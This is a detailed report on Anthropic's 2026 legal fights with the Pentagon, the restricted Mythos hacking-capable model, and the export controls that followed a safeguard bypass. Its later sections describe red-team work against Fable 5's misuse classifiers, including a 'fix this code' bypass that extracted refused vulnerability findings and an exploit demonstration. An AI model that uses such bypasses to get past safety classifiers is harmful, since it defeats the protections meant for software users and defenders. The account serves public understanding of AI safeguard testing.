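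Courts give the government more room to act on speech when it is managing its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this looser standard did not apply, because barring a company from doing business with private firms goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that standard too, because the sanctions were far broader than the supposed risk required. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

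### Evidence that the sanctions deterred speech

The legal test is whether the sanctions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, so Anthropic did not have to prove that they had silenced anyone. The government did not contest this part of the test, but Lin still cited two briefs from outsiders. In one, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the sanctions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. In the other, trade associations said their members, who sell to the government, feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process".

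She also considered how much money Anthropic could lose, since a large enough loss would make most companies hesitate to speak. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the risks of dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

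The government replied that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" and had become more valuable. Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had protected the company since March. That is plausible, but it also means the full sanctions operated for at most about four weeks. The evidence of lost business is fairly concrete. On speech, the District Court had sworn estimates and the fears of interested parties. These were enough for the legal test, but the court did not identify a particular warning that a company had withheld.

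### Notice and the limits of § 3252

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually requires the government to hear someone's side before it attaches a damaging label and takes away a legal right. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies", should have had notice and a chance to respond. Lin compared Anthropic's position with Hesai's and saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

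A hearing could have changed what officials believed, because Michael's main technical fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic delivers its models. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government also did not show an emergency. By the time of her ruling, the injunction had been in force for five months and the government had identified no resulting harm.

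Lin also held that the designation did not fit § 3252. She read "sabotage", "maliciously" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and tried to write them into a contract. If a difficult negotiator could count as an adversary, the law would hardly restrict the secretary.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but the file contained no discussion of any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the regulation had not changed. He finished the memorandum on the first working day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order for military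 contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies on some claims because those agencies had taken only temporary steps or none.

Some conservatives joined Anthropic's usual allies in praising her ruling. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its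 technology". This argument is more serious than the one about backdoors, and a version of it prevailed in Washington a month later.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI disputes, quotes the opinion at length.

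The ruling depended on the word "manipulate". Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning harm. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides during training how Claude will behave. If it trains Claude to refuse a task the military wants done, it has arguably manipulated the product to deny a function.

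Katsas also used this reading to answer Anthropic's technical defence that it had no backdoor and no remote "kill switch". He said the military could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would therefore need newer models, each of which Anthropic would shape through training. Lin had treated the Pentagon's control over when to install a new model as a protection, but Katsas thought its continuing need for new models left it exposed to Anthropic's choices.

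The majority also did not object to the lack of milder measures. They held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's every use of Claude. They also excused the lack of notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider, so they reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. In their view, due process allowed a hearing afterwards because the department had needed to move quickly.

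Anthropic had questioned that urgency in March, when it asked the court to suspend the designation. It pointed out that the Pentagon wanted contractors to stop using Claude at once but expected Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months. That is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to allow a few days' notice, even though a transition period is sensible for a product in heavy use.

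Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is speech protected by the Constitution, but he found that it had not caused the exclusion. He wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not accept a term the department "deemed essential", not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

That contrast does not fully answer Lin's finding. She relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms, and much less on its general support for regulation. Michael had listed that criticism as a reason the risk had grown. The refusal was certainly a cause, because nobody at the Pentagon had proposed a designation before the contract dispute. But Michael's memorandum makes it hard to be confident that a quiet refusal would have led to the same penalty.

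Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". During oral argument in May, she had said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

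Henderson's reading seems better, though the statute can support either. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so each of them manipulates its product under the majority's definition. The classifiers on OpenAI's Pentagon service could block a function just as effectively as Claude's training. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards and rejected Anthropic's limits, but the majority's definition does not distinguish between them, so the distinction depends on the secretary's judgement.

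### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, because that law defines risk more narrowly. Section 3252 concerns adversaries, while the 2018 law covers any person, so a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law but not under § 3252. The rulings also govern different measures. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit's keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law.

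The two courts do disagree on the constitutional questions. They considered the same dispute and largely the same memorandum but drew different conclusions about the government's motive and whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Neither court has authority over the other, so the disagreement can last until a higher court takes it up.

Contractors have to plan around both rulings. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a risk and left suppliers less certain of where they stand.

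Both courts treat criticism of government policy as protected speech. In practice, the protection is weaker for a company that both criticises and refuses the Pentagon's terms, because the D.C. Circuit's approach lets officials cite the refusal as the reason for a penalty.

The risk a company takes in disclosing its product's limits can depend on whether it also restricts the product's use. Amodei had told the Pentagon that his proposed restrictions came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. Suppose the fictional lab Halden finds that its model often misidentifies vehicles at night. If Halden only reports this, neither ruling makes the report a ground for exclusion. If it also forbids the military to use the model for targeting, Lin's ruling would treat the refusal as an openly stated negotiating position, and the Pentagon could respond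 by buying elsewhere. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, officials could take the same refusal as a sign that Halden might train its next model to decline the work, and exclude Halden from contractors' products as well. Halden would be safest if it disclosed the flaw and let the Pentagon decide what to do about it, but it may be unwilling to do that if it expects the model to kill the wrong people.

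### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

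The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

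In California, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, without seeking an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, Lin replaced the temporary protection with a permanent one and refused to delay her order by even a week. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remains in force unless a court intervenes.

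## What did Anthropic tell the government about Mythos, and what came out anyway?

While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, it was warning other parts of the government about Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. On 7 April 2026 it announced that only selected organisations would get the model. Much of this was already public, because twelve days earlier Fortune had published parts of a draft announcement that Anthropic had left on an unsecured server. The private warnings helped bring Anthropic back into talks with the White House, but a later dispute over who was using Mythos turned some officials against the company again.

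### What Mythos could do

A zero-day is a security flaw that a program's own developers don't know about. Such flaws can let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

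An attacker also has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and often has to combine several flaws. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several weaknesses so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) worried most about this ability to assemble a complete attack.

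These claims came from the company selling the model, but outsiders could check some of them. The maintainers of the three programs had already patched the flaws Anthropic described, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. If Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it had them in April.

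In a technical post, Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. This was a strong reason to limit access, because attackers with Mythos could have found the same flaws before they were patched. Anthropic also had yet to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

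Some security experts and open-source developers argued that every defender should have the model, according to Fortune (2026). With so many flaws unpatched, a general release in April would have helped attackers too. But restricting the model means somebody has to choose who gets it, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". Herrera and Nolan report, however, that Anthropic consulted US security agencies about the 40 or so additional organisations.

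### The leaked draft and the uninvited users

The March leak was an accident. Anthropic's website software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, so anyone who knew how to request the files could retrieve them. There were close to 3,000 unpublished files, many of them old banners and logos, and two security researchers separately found the draft announcement in the collection. When Fortune contacted Anthropic on 26 March, the company closed off the files and blamed "human error".

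In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to let defenders use it first. The company confirmed that the model existed and that early customers were testing it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The leak probably gave attackers little they could use, since Anthropic said the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture. But it made the company look careless about security just as it was asking officials to heed its warnings. Five days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

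A potentially more serious lapse came to light on 21 April, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The report cited one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen. The users had reportedly guessed where to find the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they had not used it for cybersecurity.

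Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm it. If the report is right, outsiders gained access to the model itself on the first day of a programme designed to keep it from them. The report did not stop the administration from seeking more access to Mythos. Eight days later, Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use the model despite the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

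### The private briefings

By 29 March, Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It is less clear when the warnings began. On 10 April Fortune, citing Axios, reported that they had started at least a month earlier. That would mean Anthropic was briefing the government before the leak and within days of receiving the Pentagon's designation, but the Axios article of 29 March gives no starting date. An Anthropic official confirmed to The Hill that the company had briefed senior officials across the government before releasing the model to anyone outside (*Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert*, 2026), though some of them may still have learned of Mythos from Fortune first.

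Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, among others. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which advises banks and power plants on cyber threats, had no access to the model as of 21 April. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether that was why it had been slow to get the model. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly evaluating Mythos. The NSA was using it despite the designation by its parent department, the Pentagon. The Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were negotiating for wider access.

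The Treasury acted fastest on what it had learned. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Regulators consider all the banks involved important to the stability of the whole financial system. Anthropic's published examples did not include an attack on a bank, but its researchers had used Mythos to break into a browser so that a malicious website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that Bessent was also worried about payment rails, the networks that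 move money between banks.

Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision. The leaked draft supports Anthropic's account, because it already contained a plan for a cautious release that would go to defenders first. Anthropic may also have promised officials something more. Either way, Hassett's remark gave the impression that a general release would need the government's agreement.

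### How alarmed was the White House?

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives, including Amodei, about the security of AI models, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). In May the Wall Street Journal described what may have been the same call, though it dated the call to April and listed somewhat different participants. On that call Vance warned that attacks using such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope. A White House briefing had helped to alarm him, according to the Journal's article, which Sarkari Forms republished as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

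In September, Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) gave a more dramatic account, describing calls that went on around the clock for days. The panic in the headline had occurred in the spring, when Mythos was first released, not in September. Raw Story was summarising another Wall Street Journal article, and the phrase "red flashing light" came from one unnamed senior official.

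Other reporting supports the account of alarm among officials, but doesn't confirm how strong it was. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent privately complained about slow progress on AI policy and thought a top White House cyber official was not moving quickly enough. Hassett spoke publicly of "a sense of urgency". But some officials and congressional aides feared an overreaction, the Journal reported in May, citing people familiar with the debate. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October, advised people in April to "take this seriously" but also asked whether Anthropic's warnings were a tactic, PBS reported. By May he was saying on his podcast that Mythos was not an existential threat as long as people used AI tools to strengthen their defences.

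The alarm also gave officials a reason to care who else had the model, and they asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more organisations. The Journal attributed the government's opposition to a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was already discussing further organisations with the government. So by early May, the company knew that officials wanted a say in any expansion.

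### The 50 extra names

In the following weeks, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that it wanted to add to Glasswing. The administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials that about 50 more organisations had access. The Washington Post first reported this on 15 June, citing two anonymous White House officials, as Asia Business Daily noted in *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

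Anthropic did not name the extra organisations for several days, and the administration began considering export controls during that time, according to SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, which summarises the Post's story. Herrera and Nolan's retelling in Fortune includes no explanation from Anthropic for adding the organisations without approval.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 organisations were joining Glasswing. Herald Business reported that they came from 15 countries and that the South Korean ones included Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and a government internet security agency. The total is close to 111 plus 50, so this was probably the same expansion.

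One of the extra organisations was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks before mid-June the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms firm, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. Other news accounts suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which said "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". South Korea's three main telecoms operators all denied any connection to the affair. The published summaries of the Post's story do not give the basis for the officials' suspicion.

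The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An agency that breaks into foreign networks loses some of its ways in when organisations around the world find and patch their flaws. This could have given the NSA a motive besides distrust of Anthropic for wanting fewer users abroad, but whether it influenced the agency is a guess.

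### Did the list undo the work of the briefings?

Relations improved after the briefings. The White House called Amodei's 17 April meeting with Wiles and Bessent "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). In Axios's *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), one official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another complained that the company was successfully using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

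Much of this came from need rather than trust. Officials wanted a powerful model that only Anthropic could supply, and government testers could try it themselves instead of taking the company's word. The briefings did at least persuade officials to look at the model, even though they had reason to suspect a sales pitch.

The approval of the 111 organisations is better evidence of trust. Officials had wanted to stop the expansion in early May, but a few weeks later they accepted Anthropic's list, which no law had required it to submit. The extra 50 organisations damaged this arrangement even if all of them were harmless, because officials learned that the list they had approved was incomplete. Anthropic told them about the additions itself, but only after those organisations had access.

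It is harder to judge how much damage this did. The Post's two officials spoke three days after the administration imposed export controls, when they had strong reason to portray Anthropic as unreliable. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 had helped bring about the controls. The Post disclosed his ownership, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* (2026) advised readers to keep it in mind, since the Post's story made Amazon's role look less decisive. But the source close to Anthropic confirmed that the government had demanded a telecoms company's removal, so officials did not invent the whole dispute afterwards to justify the controls.

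## How did a private warning from Amazon take two AI models offline?

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration that his researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. By about 10 p.m. on Friday, nobody could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Officials thought the bypass exposed a dangerous hacking tool, while Anthropic thought it exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't already do. The two sides had one afternoon to settle the question, and they had little trust in each other after their quarrels over the Pentagon contract and the Mythos access list.

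### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had made generally available. To keep the model's hacking capabilities from the public, the company added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and said that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. Mythos 5 did not have this block on cybersecurity work, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it.

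The safety of the public release therefore depended on the classifiers. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and could not get Fable 5 to comply with any harmful cyber request. But the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak after a short time with the model. Anthropic wrote that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help.

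So Anthropic had said publicly, before anything went wrong, that someone might eventually get past its safeguards. After the shutdown, an administration official made a similar point to criticize the company, telling Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

### What officials knew before the launch

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the planned release date several times and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. By 15 June the company was making the stronger claim that the government had given "explicit approval", Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. The news accounts cite no document that would settle whether officials approved the release or only did not object to it.

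Some government staff also knew the safeguards first-hand. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

Fable 5 came out a week after President Trump signed his executive order on AI security. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the order's first test case. But the order's voluntary framework was not due until August. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that Anthropic annoyed officials by welcoming the order and then releasing Fable 5 before the review process existed. Anthropic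 could hardly have followed an unfinished process, but it could have delayed the release until the process was ready.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities, read the research paper and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with publicly recorded flaws, and some new code in which the researchers had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked the models to do that instead. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

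A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so when the researchers asked Fable 5 for a repair, they got information it had just declined to give them. An attacker could do the same, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris had mentioned only scripts for testing patches. The two descriptions may refer to the same output, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack it is supposed to stop. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs. He considered this "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", GeekWire reported.

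### Thursday: the calls to Washington

Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, although Kahn wrote that it was unclear when the two companies were first in touch about it. On Thursday, Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the frontier models, including those from other labs. Herrera and Nolan attribute this sequence to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon.

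In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, published by Politico, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. This makes the warning seem less accidental, but both accounts could be true if officials had already asked Amazon what it thought of the model. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests because of a government request, as Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* the model. If it did, officials were using Amazon, an Anthropic investor, to check Anthropic's assurances.

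Amazon gave officials its report on Thursday night. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but did not name them or describe what they said. Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround, which unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic, however, said it understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and the published accounts describe no other. Five separate discoveries would make the officials' alarm easy to understand, but the calls alone show only that other firms were worried.

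The White House asked the NSA to help check the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a reposted Wired article based on unnamed sources. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials felt they now had "proof". The reports don't specify what the NSA had tested. This matters because confirming that Amazon's request worked would prove little about the model's most dangerous abilities, whereas getting the model to plan a complete attack would have justified urgent action.

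### Friday: from noon to 10 p.m.

On Friday morning Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. Bessent joined remotely on his way to an event in Houston.

Officials first asked for Amodei around noon Eastern time, according to a person close to Anthropic. The same person told Cai and Haslett that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

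Amodei took part in three calls that day with a changing group of about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, joined some of the calls. Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, much less dangerous than a method that would remove all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the models, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a repost of the Politico story. A senior White House official said that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

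The 90 minutes would have run out at about 2:30 p.m., but the government did not act then. The Decoder reports that the deadline came with the official letter, which conflicts with the Anthropic source's account. If the earlier time is right, officials kept talking for almost three hours after their own deadline, which supports their claim that they wanted a voluntary solution. A senior White House official told the Wall Street Journal that President Trump approved the controls despite worrying that they would hinder innovation, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*.

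Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

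### Two accounts of the same afternoon

Most public information about the calls comes from anonymous sources. The main exceptions are Anthropic's published statements and spokespeople, and Trump's adviser David Sacks, who gave his version on X on Saturday.

| Disputed point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat (unnamed officials, Cai and Haslett) | "Absolutely false" (spokesperson, Cai and Haslett); executives were in touch within 15 minutes (unnamed, Fox Business) |
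| The request | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Sacks, on the record, Nolan) | Take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (unnamed, Fox Business) |
| The evidence | The NSA's review gave officials "proof" (unnamed, Cai and Haslett) | The government gave only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass (on the record, Anthropic) |
| The response | Amodei refused (Sacks, on the record, Nolan); the company said it was "not a real issue" (unnamed, Axios) | Anthropic never refused to fix anything (unnamed, Fox Business) |
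| The controls | A last resort after "begging them for hours" (unnamed, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*) | The result of "a misunderstanding" (on the record, Anthropic) |

Cai and Haslett do not name Sacks among the participants, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. His post is still the clearest public statement of the government's complaint. He wrote that Anthropic had always said safety must come first, but had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

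The two accounts of the refusal conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that Amodei disputed the officials' view of the risk, and he evidently did not take the models down when they asked. The officials had let him choose between fixing the models and withdrawing them, and he did neither, so they could reasonably call that a refusal. Anthropic could reply that asking for more information is not refusing to fix something. The 90-minute deadline also left little time to train and test a better classifier, so in practice the immediate demand was to switch the model off.

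Anthropic's complaint about missing details also needs qualification. Amodei and his colleagues told officials that Amazon's technique was simple and that other models could do the same, so they knew at some point on Friday which finding was at issue. By that evening, the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. But it seems to have lacked the government's reasoning, including whatever the NSA had concluded. That made it hard for Amodei to answer the officials' worry, or to discover that he had underestimated it.

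Existing distrust made this worse. The Journal's sources said the administration had long felt it could not trust Anthropic to manage its new model's security risks, and that Friday's call with Amodei reinforced that feeling. One official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance: "Now those people are questioning that. They screwed us." Officials who had defended Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute apparently felt it had embarrassed them.

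### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic tested its claim that the finding was ordinary by trying other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. It also reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The evidence comes from the company under investigation, but Amazon or the government could check it because it concerns specific outputs from models that other people can use.

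The comparison doesn't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Asking Fable 5 to fix a large and important program might reveal flaws that weaker models can't find, and Amazon's examples may have been too easy to show the difference. Anthropic responds that the bypass reached only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had blocked out of caution, and none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Kahn likewise reports that, as Moussouris described it, the bypass did not unlock the model's most potent skill, combining several flaws into a complete attack.

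Moussouris thought the behaviour was not a fault. She argued that defenders have to ask AI to repair code and write tests that confirm the repair, and that removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, helped renegotiate an international export control agreement that had accidentally covered security research, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department.

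She also got the paper from Anthropic, which had asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Readers can judge her argument about defensive work on its merits, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she could not assess any separate evidence the NSA had.

Officials also had a political objection to her. A source told Axios that, after the shutdown, it did not help that Anthropic had enlisted someone the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", or that Chris Krebs, a security official Trump had fired, praised her. Kahn inferred that hiring her might have helped bring on the controls. But Axios places the reaction after the models went offline, so it is better evidence that officials gave little weight to an outside opinion that came through Anthropic than that hiring her contributed to the controls.

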